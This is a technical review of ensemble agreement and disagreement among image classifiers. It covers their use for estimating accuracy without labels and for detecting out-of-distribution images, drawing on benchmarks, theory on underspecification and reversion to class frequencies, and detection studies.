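Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels in *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, 27 of them image datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, where 1 means the method ranked the models in exactly the right order.

The method based on agreement-on-the-line had these correlations on some of the datasets:

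| Dataset | What the new images are | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Re-collected photographs | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Corrupted photographs | 0.991 |
| ObjectNet | Objects from unusual viewpoints | 0.973 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 0.926 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife from other cameras | 0.508 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a strong model misclassified them | 0.197 |
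| CelebA | Faces from a group that models often misclassify | 0.162 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue from another hospital | −0.637 |

Yu and colleagues count a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. But its correlation on Camelyon17 was negative, which means it tended to rank less accurate models higher, so choosing the model with the best score would have been worse than choosing at random.

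A high correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are accurate, since a method could overestimate every model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and still rank the models perfectly. Judging how well agreement estimates accuracy therefore also requires the estimation errors that Baek and colleagues report in percentage points.

Two papers look for information beyond the ensemble's own labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that methods relying only on the models under evaluation become less reliable under shift because those models' predictions are biased, so it adds a foundation model as an outside guide. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) trains a small predictor to estimate, from one foundation model's features for an image, how consistently other foundation models represent that image. If the predictor is reliable,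 some of the information in an ensemble's agreement is already available from a single model.

### Hard images or distant images?

The fall in agreement on new images may reflect how far the images lie from the training data, or how difficult they are, meaning how often the networks get them wrong. If it reflects difficulty, a detector based on agreement would flag hard but familiar images and miss easy ones from a new source.

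Images can be hard to classify even when they come from the same source as the training set. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different models on the ImageNet validation set. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%. Mislabelling explained only a small part of the images that the models got wrong together. People shown one image from each group could tell which was harder for the models 81% of the time, so the difficulty is at least partly visible in the images.

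Two networks can both misclassify an image but give it different wrong labels. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' tests, networks from separate ImageNet training runs disagreed far more often on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. Hard images from the training distribution therefore produce much of the disagreement that we would expect from unfamiliar images if disagreement depended on distance from the training data.

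CIFAR-10.1 strengthens the case that image difficulty affects agreement. Discriminators could barely distinguish this re-collected test set from the original, so by that measure the two sets are almost the same distance from the training data. Yet on Baek and colleagues' lines, networks that agree on 80% of the original images agree on only 70% of CIFAR-10.1, and accuracy falls by about as much. Slightly harder images would produce this result, but distance can't easily explain it unless the discriminators failed to detect an important difference.

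We can also ask how much of a fall in agreement remains after allowing for accuracy. If two networks with accuracies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ make independent mistakes spread evenly over $K$ categories, their expected agreement is

$$\alpha\beta+\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{K-1}.$$

Fort and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for disagreement. For the two ImageNet runs, expected agreement is 58% on ImageNet and, using the accuracy predicted by Baek and colleagues' line, 41% on ImageNetV2. Actual agreement is 85% on ImageNet, and the agreement line predicts 77% on ImageNetV2. Dividing the excess over expected agreement by the largest possible excess, as in Cohen's kappa, gives 0.64 on ImageNet and 0.61 on ImageNetV2. Nearly all the fall in agreement goes with the fall in accuracy, so distance explains little separately. This is only a rough check because it combines results from different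 sets of networks.

Distance may still matter indirectly, by making images harder. Deng and Zheng found that accuracy fell steadily as altered test sets moved further from the training set in feature space. Fog and other corruptions increase both distance and difficulty, so results on corrupted images cannot separate their effects. A better test would compare agreement on datasets that differ in distance from the training data but on which the networks are equally accurate. Lower agreement on the more distant datasets would then show that distance has an effect of its own.

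Difficulty doesn't fully explain agreement either, because networks can agree on a wrong answer. In the CelebA test in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, networks classify whether a face has blond hair, and all the test images show blond men. Most of the blond people in the training images are women, and networks tend to label the men "not blond" with high confidence. These images are hard, in that accuracy is low, but networks that have learned the same false cue will agree on them. Low agreement therefore indicates mistakes that vary between networks, but measuring agreement can miss mistakes that the networks share.

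## Why agreement falls, and when it should not

The usual explanation for low agreement on unfamiliar images is that training leaves a network's behaviour on them open. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training fits a network's outputs on the training images, which largely settles its outputs on very similar images too.
2. Many different sets of weights fit the training images equally well, and the random seed decides which set a training run reaches.
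3. These sets of weights behave differently on other images, so the networks' labels diverge as images get further from the training data.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that separate runs behave independently wherever the training data do not constrain them. Runs that share an architecture, a dataset and an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) may not behave independently there.

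### What training leaves open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has infinitely many solutions. In vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they found that networks differing only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, had similar accuracy on held-out data but behaved differently on tests that used other data.

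A model with two weights shows how this happens. It predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its only training example is the input $(1,0)$ with the answer 1. Training moves $w_1$ to 1 but leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value, because $x_2$ is 0 in the example. The prediction for a new input $(1,c)$ is then $1+c\,w_2$. If starting values have a standard deviation of $\alpha$ across runs, predictions have a standard deviation of $\alpha|c|$, so disagreement grows as $c$ moves away from 0.

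The input $(5,0)$ is also far from the training example, yet every run predicts exactly 5. The runs disagree here only when an input is far away in a direction that the training data did not cover.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general version for linear models with more weights than training examples. The variance between runs at an input $x$ is

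$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ at right angles to all the training inputs. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula had a median error of 1.9%. Disagreement therefore depends on $\alpha$, a training setting, as well as on the data. With $\alpha=0$, all the runs would agree everywhere, however little they had learned.

A similar formula applies to very wide neural networks trained to convergence on squared error. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, build on the result that such a network's final output is

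$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

Here $f_0$ is the network before training, $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and their answers, and $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. If $\Theta(x,X)$ is close to zero for an unfamiliar image, training hardly changes the output for that image, so each run keeps its own random starting output.

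But $\Theta$ can grow with distance. Ziomek and colleagues show that in plain networks it grows without limit as an input gets larger, at least when the input points in broadly the same direction as the training inputs. Training then influences distant inputs more than near ones.

### Are separate runs independent?

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) states the missing assumption, that models fitting the data must agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones. The paper gives a simple case where this fails. Suppose a model can represent only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ on every input. Once the training data rule out $h$, only $g$ remains, so there is no disagreement on any input, however far it is from the data.

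Neural networks can represent far more functions than this, but their architecture still makes some functions more likely than others. D'Angelo and Henning computed the exact uncertainty of infinitely wide networks on small artificial datasets. The uncertainty did not follow the location of the training data with common architectures, though it did with a method that treats two inputs as related only if they are close together.

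Direct evidence also shows that separate runs share behaviour on unfamiliar images. Dai's retrained networks all labelled noise "bird", and copies of one ImageNet network agreed on 64% of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. Network width may also affect agreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Wider networks differed less in their output probabilities, even on pictures of clothing and house numbers, although accuracy on digits hardly changed. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports similar convergence between runs for networks that process graphs instead of images.

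Kirsch's speculative explanation is that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. The formula for wide networks does not support this, because it includes the network's output before training, $f_0(x)$, which differs from run to run. Only the trained networks' average output over starting weights is fixed. Individual networks would converge to the same function if their starting outputs were negligible, but otherwise some disagreement remains at any width.

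Networks can also agree because they have all learned to make the same uncertain prediction. Young describes a task in which a coin flip decides the answer to a question but leaves no trace in the data a network receives. Every well-trained network therefore predicts 50%, the best available prediction. In a slightly noisier version, the mutual information between eight networks, a measure of their disagreement, fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty about the coin stayed at 0.368. The networks agreed only because they had the same best prediction, and image classifiers may agree on unfamiliar images for a similar reason.

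### Outputs drift towards the class frequencies

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to approach a constant close to the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network gave it for every input.

For a classifier, this is the set of class frequencies in the training data. If class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the training images and a network always outputs the probabilities $p$, its average loss is

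$$-\sum_k \pi_k\ln p_k = H(\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,p).$$

The first term is the entropy of the class frequencies, which the network cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when $p=\pi$. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, the optimal constant solution assigns each class a probability of 10%.

The experiments covered eight datasets, including these image classification tasks:

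| Training images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same kinds of photograph with artificial corruptions |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Sketches, and artistic renditions such as cartoons |
| Product pictures of household and office objects | Photographs, clip art and artworks of the same objects |
| 17 classes of living things | New subtypes of the same classes |
| 26 classes of non-living things | New subtypes of the same classes |

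The other tasks used face photographs, skin images and text reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple discriminator on features from an ImageNet network. The set's score was the discriminator's average estimate of the probability that an image in the set was not a training image. The score is 0.5 if the set is indistinguishable from the training data and 1 if the discriminator separates them perfectly. A deliberately weak discriminator is useful because strong ones often separate even similar sets almost perfectly.

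They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each classifier's outputs from the optimal constant solution and averaged it over the set. Outputs were closer to this constant on sets with higher scores. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that both measurements have limits. A set containing only one type of training image is easy to distinguish from the full training set, even though the classifier may classify its images well. Average distances from the constant are comparable only between sets with a similar mix of labels.

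### How shrinking features produce this

Each layer of a network multiplies its input features by a weight matrix, adds its biases and applies a non-linear function. Features from training images mostly lie in the few directions that the weights amplify. Kang and colleagues found that features from unfamiliar images align less with those directions, so they come out of the multiplication smaller. This shrinkage grows from layer to layer, and near the output the biases dominate.

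To find out what the biases produce alone, they calculated a network's output with all the features at a late layer set to zero. This output was close to the optimal constant solution. They observed the pattern in a small network shown rotated digits, a CIFAR-10 network shown noisy photographs and an ImageNet network shown sketches and renditions.

Their mathematical analysis covers only simplified networks with two classes and a single bias in the last layer. In these networks, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (−1 or +1) of the training images closest to the boundary between the classes. It therefore reflects the overall class frequencies only if those images have class proportions similar to those of the whole training set.

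Networks did not revert in every test. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool a network, its features grew larger and its outputs moved further from the constant. A network that estimates age from faces reverted on blurred faces but not on faces with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues cannot fully explain when reversion occurs.

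### Near-ties can scatter the labels

Kang and colleagues measured probabilities and did not compare the top labels of separate networks, so the effects on agreement described here are inferred from their results. These effects depend on the class frequencies.

Suppose two networks classify pictures as cats, dogs or birds, and all three are equally common in training. Each network's raw scores are its biases plus $s$ times the evidence in the picture, where $s$ falls as features shrink. For one picture of a cat, the evidence is (3, 1, 0) in both networks. Their biases differ slightly: (0, 0.05, 0) in network A and (0, 0, 0.05) in network B. The output probabilities for cat, dog and bird are then:

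| $s$ | Network A | Top label | Network B | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.839, 0.119, 0.042) | cat | (0.842, 0.114, 0.044) | cat |
| 0.1 | (0.384, 0.331, 0.285) | cat | (0.385, 0.315, 0.300) | cat |
| 0.01 | (0.333, 0.343, 0.323) | dog | (0.333, 0.327, 0.340) | bird |

In every row, the two networks' probabilities for each class differ by at most 0.02. In the last row, both networks are very close to the optimal constant solution of one third for each class, yet they give different labels.

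The networks assign different labels because the evidence becomes weaker than the small differences between their biases. Shrinking the scores would not cause this by itself, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

The example also implies that when $s$ is tiny, each network gives every picture the same label, "dog" for network A and "bird" for network B. Menn and colleagues found similar behaviour on noise, although Dai's check of one network's last layer suggests that biases alone may not explain it.

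### Unequal classes should make labels agree

Now suppose that 70% of the training images are cats, 20% are dogs and 10% are birds. To match these frequencies, the networks' biases become the logarithms of the three shares, plus the same small differences as before. For a picture of a bird with the evidence (0, 1, 3), the networks choose the label "bird" with probabilities of 61% and 63% at $s=1$. At $s=0.1$, both choose "cat" with a probability of 66%.

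Weakening the evidence further does not change the label, because the lead for "cat" is far larger than the differences between the networks. An ensemble of 27 such networks would have an agreement score of 1 on any sufficiently unfamiliar image.

We can calculate how close to the class frequencies a network must be for this to happen. Let $g$ be the difference between the shares of the most common class and the next most common. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far probabilities can differ when their divergence is small, the network's top label must be the most common class if

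$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\pi)<\frac{g^2}{2}.$$

In the example $g$ is 0.5, so any two networks with a divergence below 0.125 nats must both answer "cat". Kang and colleagues measured the same divergence, but the condition applies to individual images, not to averages over a dataset. When the most common classes are equally frequent, $g$ is zero and the condition does not guarantee agreement, however close the outputs are.

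Agreement would then be misleading when one class is much more common than the rest. If most training scans in a medical dataset are healthy, reversion would lead every network to label an unfamiliar scan "healthy". The four-set comparison by Hacohen and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size. Researchers could test this by training ensembles on balanced and unbalanced versions of the same dataset, then comparing their agreement on new images.

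### Confidence can also grow with distance

An earlier theorem seems to contradict reversion. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks whose non-linear step is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes such a network give one label a probability close to 1.

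A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region its raw scores are a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it. As we multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, it therefore ends up in one region and stays there. Its raw scores in that region are

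$$v(\alpha x)=\alpha Vx+a,$$

where $V$ is a matrix with one row for each label and $a$ is a list of constants. If no two rows of $V$ are identical, one label almost always has the largest value in $Vx$, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two labels and a lead of 0.1, the favoured label has a probability of 52%. If the lead grows to 1 the probability is 73%, and at 10 it is 99.995%.

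Hein and colleagues checked this by scaling up random noise images until each network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

The theorem concerns a single network, and two networks could become certain of different labels. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to ensembles of ReLU networks. They increase one value of the input without limit and assume that, in the region each network finally reaches, the matrix $V$ has no zero entries. Four common uncertainty scores then settle at fixed values:

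- the highest output probability
- the variance of the networks' probabilities
- the entropy of their averaged prediction
- their mutual information

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably identify OOD inputs. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that disagreement eventually stops changing with distance. It can still level off at a high value. For example, if each of 27 networks becomes certain of one label, their mutual information is 0 when they all agree but 0.69 when they split 14 to 13 between two labels.

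Their illustrations use artificial data with only two input values. An ensemble trained to keep its members diverse had less uniform uncertainty far from the data than an ordinary ensemble. They do not establish how the final level of uncertainty depends on the networks' disagreement.

### Images cannot go to infinity

Both theorems rely on inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying a photograph that contains a fully white pixel by any number above 1 pushes that pixel out of range. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem requires a single input value to rise without limit, which this range also prevents. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images.

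Networks can still be highly confident on images within the valid range. After scaling up the noise images, Hein and colleagues clipped them back into range by setting every value above 1 to 1. Their networks with ordinary training were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. At the CIFAR-10 network's median scaling factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the images are mostly white with darker specks. The theorem does not explain this confidence, because clipping changes the pattern as well as the brightness.

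### Why confidence falls in one case and rises in the other

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that the results apply to different settings. Softmax probabilities are bounded, normalisation layers limit the size of features, and the output for unfamiliar high-dimensional inputs tends to depend on little more than the biases. But networks with an unbounded output, few inputs and no normalisation can produce ever larger values.

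Softmax's limit of 0 to 1 on outputs doesn't resolve the conflict, because Hein and colleagues' theorem is already about softmax probabilities, which stay within that range as the network becomes certain. Normalisation is not the main reason for the conflict either, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with and without it.

Some kinds of normalisation affect a network's output at extreme distances. Layer normalisation rescales the features of each input to a standard size. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded for every input, whereas the output can grow without limit if there is no such layer. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in ResNets, applies a fixed rescaling after training, so it does not prevent this growth. Even bounded scores can produce high confidence, because the classifier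 is already nearly certain when the top score leads by 10.

The kind of change to the image explains more. Multiplying an image by a growing number makes its features larger, while the sketches, rotations and noise in most of Kang and colleagues' tests made the later features smaller. In the example with cats, dogs and birds, $s$ rises or falls with the size of the features. The exceptions in their tests, altered digits and faces with impulse noise, fit this account because both produced larger features. Confidence seems to depend on how strong the features are when they reach the output, not simply on distance from the training data.

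Hein and colleagues also measured the average top probability on ordinary unfamiliar images, without any scaling. Their noise included shuffled photographs, and they smoothed all of it to resemble photographs a little more:

| Training data | Own test images | Other sets of photographs | Noise | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 74% to 80% | 83% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 53% to 59% | 61% | 1% |

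Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues' results would suggest, but the reversion was far from complete. Confidence was higher on noise than on photographs from other datasets, although noise is surely less like the training data.

These averages limit how much disagreement near-ties can explain. Two labels can tie for first place only if each has a probability of 50% or less. Since the CIFAR-10 network's top probability averaged 83% on noise, it can have been 50% or less on at most about 35% of the noise images. On the rest, the network gave one label a probability above 50%. If separately trained copies disagree about those images, they must be responding to different evidence, not just breaking ties differently.

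## Whether disagreement can flag a single unfamiliar image

A detector has to judge one image at a time, so a difference between the averages of two sets isn't enough. In the simplest case, two networks flag every image that they label differently. Let $d_{\text{old}}$ be their rate of disagreement on familiar images and $d_{\text{new}}$ their rate on unfamiliar ones. The AUROC of this detector, with ties counting half, is

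$$\frac12+\frac{d_{\text{new}}-d_{\text{old}}}{2}.$$

The ImageNet runs that Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared disagreed on 15% of test images. Even if two such networks disagreed on every unfamiliar image, the AUROC would be only 92.5%. If they disagreed on 36% of unfamiliar images, as copies of an older network did on Nguyen and colleagues' evolved patterns, the AUROC would be about 60%. The FPR@95 would be 100% in both cases, because the networks agree on only 85% of familiar images, so the detector can accept 95% of them only by accepting every image.

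Most tests of disagreement as a detector use several networks, often five, because more networks give a finer score. They compare probabilities rather than labels because probabilities carry more information.

### The early case for ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several copies of a network from different random starting weights and averaging their output probabilities. They tested whether such ensembles become less certain on categories missing from the training data:

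| Training images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Letters (NotMNIST) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) |
| ImageNet dogs | Other ImageNet categories |

Their main measure was the entropy of the averaged prediction. As the ensemble of digit-trained networks grew, this entropy stayed low on new digits but rose on letters. The rise is indirect evidence of disagreement. The expected average entropy of the individual networks does not depend on how many there are, so any systematic increase in the entropy of the averaged prediction must come from mutual information.

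Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also measured disagreement directly by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from each network to the ensemble average. This sum is the mutual information times the number of networks. The networks trained on digits agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that look less like digits.

The letters all come from one dataset, so this is some evidence that resemblance to the training data affects agreement on individual images, which the four-set comparison could not test. But the evidence comes only from looking at examples. The paper gives no error rate for using disagreement to detect unfamiliar images, and it does not compare disagreement with a single network's uncertainty.

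### Disagreement against one network's uncertainty

Xia and Bouganis made that comparison in 2022. They trained five ResNet-50 networks, differing only in random seed, on 200 ImageNet categories. The networks had an average error rate of 19.0% on test images, and averaging their predictions lowered it to 16.3%.

The nine OOD sets were:

- ImageNet categories similar to the 200 used in training
- Caltech-45 and OpenImage-O, two collections of photographs of other categories
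- iNaturalist, photographs of plants
- Textures, close-up photographs of surfaces
- microscope images of colorectal tissue
- frames from colonoscopy videos
- random noise
- ImageNet-O, photographs of unfamiliar objects that a trained network had labelled confidently

Some of their scores used energy, which comes from the raw scores $v_k$ before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$U(x)=-\ln\sum_k e^{v_k}.$$

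Energy keeps information that softmax discards. The raw scores (10, 8, 8) and (2, 0, 0) produce identical probabilities, but their energies are about −10.2 and −2.2, so the second image looks more suspicious. The results, in percent, were:

| Suspicion score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 | iNaturalist AUROC | iNaturalist FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 85.98 | 62.12 | 89.64 | 59.22 |
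| Energy of one network | 88.56 | 47.71 | 90.78 | 46.18 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 83.46 | 78.84 | 81.97 | 90.05 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 88.21 | 57.97 | 91.05 | 57.19 |
| Average entropy of the five networks | 88.07 | 57.48 | 91.67 | 52.31 |
| Average energy of the five networks | 90.16 | 43.38 | 92.43 | 40.14 |

Mutual information, the only score that measures disagreement alone, did worst. A single network's entropy was a better detector and took a fifth of the computation. On iNaturalist, mutual information had an FPR@95 of 90.05%, only slightly better than the 95% expected from accepting images at random. Its AUROC of 82% looks better because AUROC also covers thresholds that reject far more of the familiar images.

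The noise set contained 10,000 images of varying contrast and coarseness. Xia and Bouganis made some of them by enlarging noise only a few pixels wide into blurred blobs. The mean AUROC on noise was 83.6% for one network's entropy, 92.0% for its energy, and 87.0% for the entropy of the averaged prediction. Over noise, textures, the two medical sets and ImageNet-O, the average was 84.8% for mutual information and 86.7% for one network's entropy.

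Results on noise also varied widely between networks. The FPR@95 for entropy was 64.8% ± 22.8 percentage points (two standard deviations). This fits the finding that each trained network has its own near-constant response to noise. A developer who tested a single network on noise could get a very good or very bad result by chance.

### Unsure networks cannot disagree confidently

Xia and Bouganis attribute the poor result to the individual networks already being unsure on most unfamiliar images, which leaves less room for them to differ. Mutual information therefore fails partly because of the same uncertainty that makes average entropy work.

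Suppose five networks classify two images into 200 categories. The first shows a familiar but ambiguous dog. Three networks give "husky" a probability of 95% and "wolf" 5%, and the other two do the reverse. The second image shows something outside the 200 categories. Each network gives 20% to a different label and spreads the other 80% evenly over the remaining 199.

| Measure | Ambiguous dog | Unfamiliar object |
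|---|---|---|
| Average entropy (nats) | 0.20 | 4.74 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Agreement score | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Average entropy and low agreement both correctly rank the unfamiliar object as more suspicious than the dog, but mutual information ranks the dog as more suspicious. The average entropy for the unfamiliar object is 4.74 nats, which limits its mutual information to at most 0.56 nats. With five fully confident networks, mutual information could reach 1.61 nats.

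Xia and Bouganis also plotted mutual information against average entropy. At a given average entropy, mutual information was similar for familiar and unfamiliar images, though slightly higher on textures. Mutual information also varied much less than average entropy. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the sum of the two, so average entropy accounts for most of its success at flagging unfamiliar images.

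Mutual information was the best score only on ImageNet-O, whose creators chose images that misled a particular network into confident predictions. Xia and Bouganis suggest, but did not test, that the individual networks were therefore more confident on these images and so had more room to disagree. The selection may also favour disagreement because separately trained networks need not make the same mistakes as the network used to choose the images. Under either explanation, disagreement was most useful in this study on images chosen to defeat a detector based on one network's confidence.

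### Why an ensemble still helps

Disagreement can be a poor signal even though ensembles beat single networks at detecting unfamiliar images. Xia and Bouganis point out that a detector is a classifier with two categories, "familiar" and "unfamiliar". Five networks give five detectors, and averaging their scores helps if they misjudge different images.

To make this precise, they treat each network $m$ as giving a probability $P_m$ to the correct one of these two answers. The loss of the averaged detector can't exceed the average loss of the separate detectors:

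$$-\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}P_m\right)\le-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln P_m.$$

For example, if two detectors give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average loss is 0.65, while the loss of their averaged prediction is 0.51. The inequality doesn't guarantee that the average has a higher AUROC or that it beats the best member.

*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) provides independent evidence that ensemble members differ in how well they detect unfamiliar images. It compared five DenseNet-121 networks trained on ImageNet and found large differences in detection, although all five classified familiar images well.

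Averaging entropy over five networks raised the mean AUROC only from 86% to 88%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread and the networks' errors were independent, averaging would have raised it to about 99%. This rough calculation suggests that the networks mostly misjudge the same images.

A natural response is to combine models that have less in common. *COOkeD* (2025) averages the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier with those of CLIP models, which have different training data, objectives and architectures. It uses this variety to improve a shared prediction and does not use disagreement as the warning sign.

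### Holding the networks' own uncertainty fixed

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked a more exact question: do networks disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar images about which they are equally unsure? They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ by

$$U(p)=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^2,$$

which is 0 when one label has all the probability and is largest when all labels are equally likely. With this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into disagreement and average uncertainty:

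$$U(\bar p)=\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}_i\big(p^{(i)}_k\big)}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}U\big(p^{(i)}\big)}_{\text{average uncertainty}}$$

The variance is computed across the networks separately for each label. Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with five networks in each. The new images were re-collected photographs, corrupted photographs and, for the CIFAR-10 networks, the CINIC-10 images drawn from ImageNet.

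Variance tended to be higher on the new images, as the usual explanation of low agreement predicts. But among images with the same average uncertainty, the differences in expected variance were only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Networks disagreed more on the new images because more of those images produced uncertain predictions from each network.

This has a precise consequence for detection. Let $u$ be the average uncertainty for an image and $v$ the variance. The best way to combine the two is to use the ratio of their probabilities under the new and old distributions. If $v$ has the same distribution in both cases once $u$ is fixed, that term cancels:

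$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(u,v)}{p_{\text{old}}(u,v)}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(u)\,p(v\mid u)}{p_{\text{old}}(u)\,p(v\mid u)}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(u)}{p_{\text{old}}(u)}.$$

In that case, adding disagreement to a detector that already uses the networks' average uncertainty does not improve it. Disagreement can still work as a detector by itself, to the extent that it rises with average uncertainty. It fails when uncertainty becomes so high that disagreement falls again, as Xia and Bouganis found for mutual information.

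The new images in these experiments belonged to the training categories, so the study covers covariate shift but not noise or new categories. Xia and Bouganis's plots show a similar pattern, which suggests that the conclusion extends to most of their OOD sets, though textures are a partial exception.

Under the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the variance among networks on an image exactly equals the improvement from averaging their predictions. Abe and colleagues compared this improvement with the one from replacing a ResNet-18 with a single larger network whose overall score matched that of a four-member ensemble. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 across CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 across CIFAR-10.1. Images on which small networks disagree more therefore tend to be those on which a stronger network improves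 more, which supports the view that disagreement reflects difficulty more than distance from the training data.

Despite this result, disagreement between models could still be useful in principle. In the researchers' demonstration of exact Bayesian inference, which weights every possible model by how well it explains the training data, models disagreed more on OOD inputs even after allowing for noise in the data. Separately trained neural networks seem to be a poor substitute for that full range of models.

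### Newer benchmarks give mixed results

A large comparison from November 2026 is more favourable to ensembles. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many methods with ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They used each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to capture what the model has not learned, to detect unfamiliar images. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed the single-network baseline on textures and iNaturalist in average AUROC over three runs.

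Xia and Bouganis had found the opposite for mutual information on iNaturalist, but the studies differ in ways that might matter. Xia and Bouganis trained on 200 categories instead of the full ImageNet set, and they reported iNaturalist separately, whereas the *probly* benchmark averaged it with Textures. On Textures, they saw slightly more disagreement than average entropy would predict. Even if disagreement beats a single network, that doesn't show it is better than the average entropy of the same ensemble, which is the comparison that matters to someone who has already trained five networks.

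Mutual information also does well on smaller datasets. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) compared a family of uncertainty measures on several tasks in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. Mutual information was the best at detecting OOD images, in a test that used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In Hein and colleagues' tests, CIFAR-10 networks were more confident on unfamiliar photographs than CIFAR-100 networks were. So networks with few categories may stay confident enough to disagree strongly. This could explain the different results, though no one seems to have tested it.

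### Tests of the agreement score itself

Mutual information and the agreement score can rank images in opposite orders, as the dog and the unfamiliar object show. The agreement score counts each network's top label in full, even when the network is unsure. High average entropy therefore limits mutual information but not the agreement score. If near-ties between labels lead the networks to choose different ones on unfamiliar images, the agreement score could detect those images even where mutual information fails. However, it also gives full weight to disagreements caused by near-ties on familiar images.

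Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier come closest to testing label disagreement. One of their measures is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_k p^{(i)}_k-p^{(i)}_{k^*}\Big),$$

where $k^*$ is the top label of the averaged prediction. Each term is the amount by which a network prefers its own top label to the ensemble's. The measure is zero when all the networks have the same top label, even if they differ greatly in confidence. Mutual information was the better detector.

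This measure still depends on probabilities, because it gives little weight to a disagreement when a network barely prefers its own label. It equals 0.36 for the ambiguous dog and 0.16 for the unfamiliar object, so it is wrong in the same way as mutual information. The result is some evidence against using label disagreement as a detector, but it doesn't establish how well the agreement score would work.

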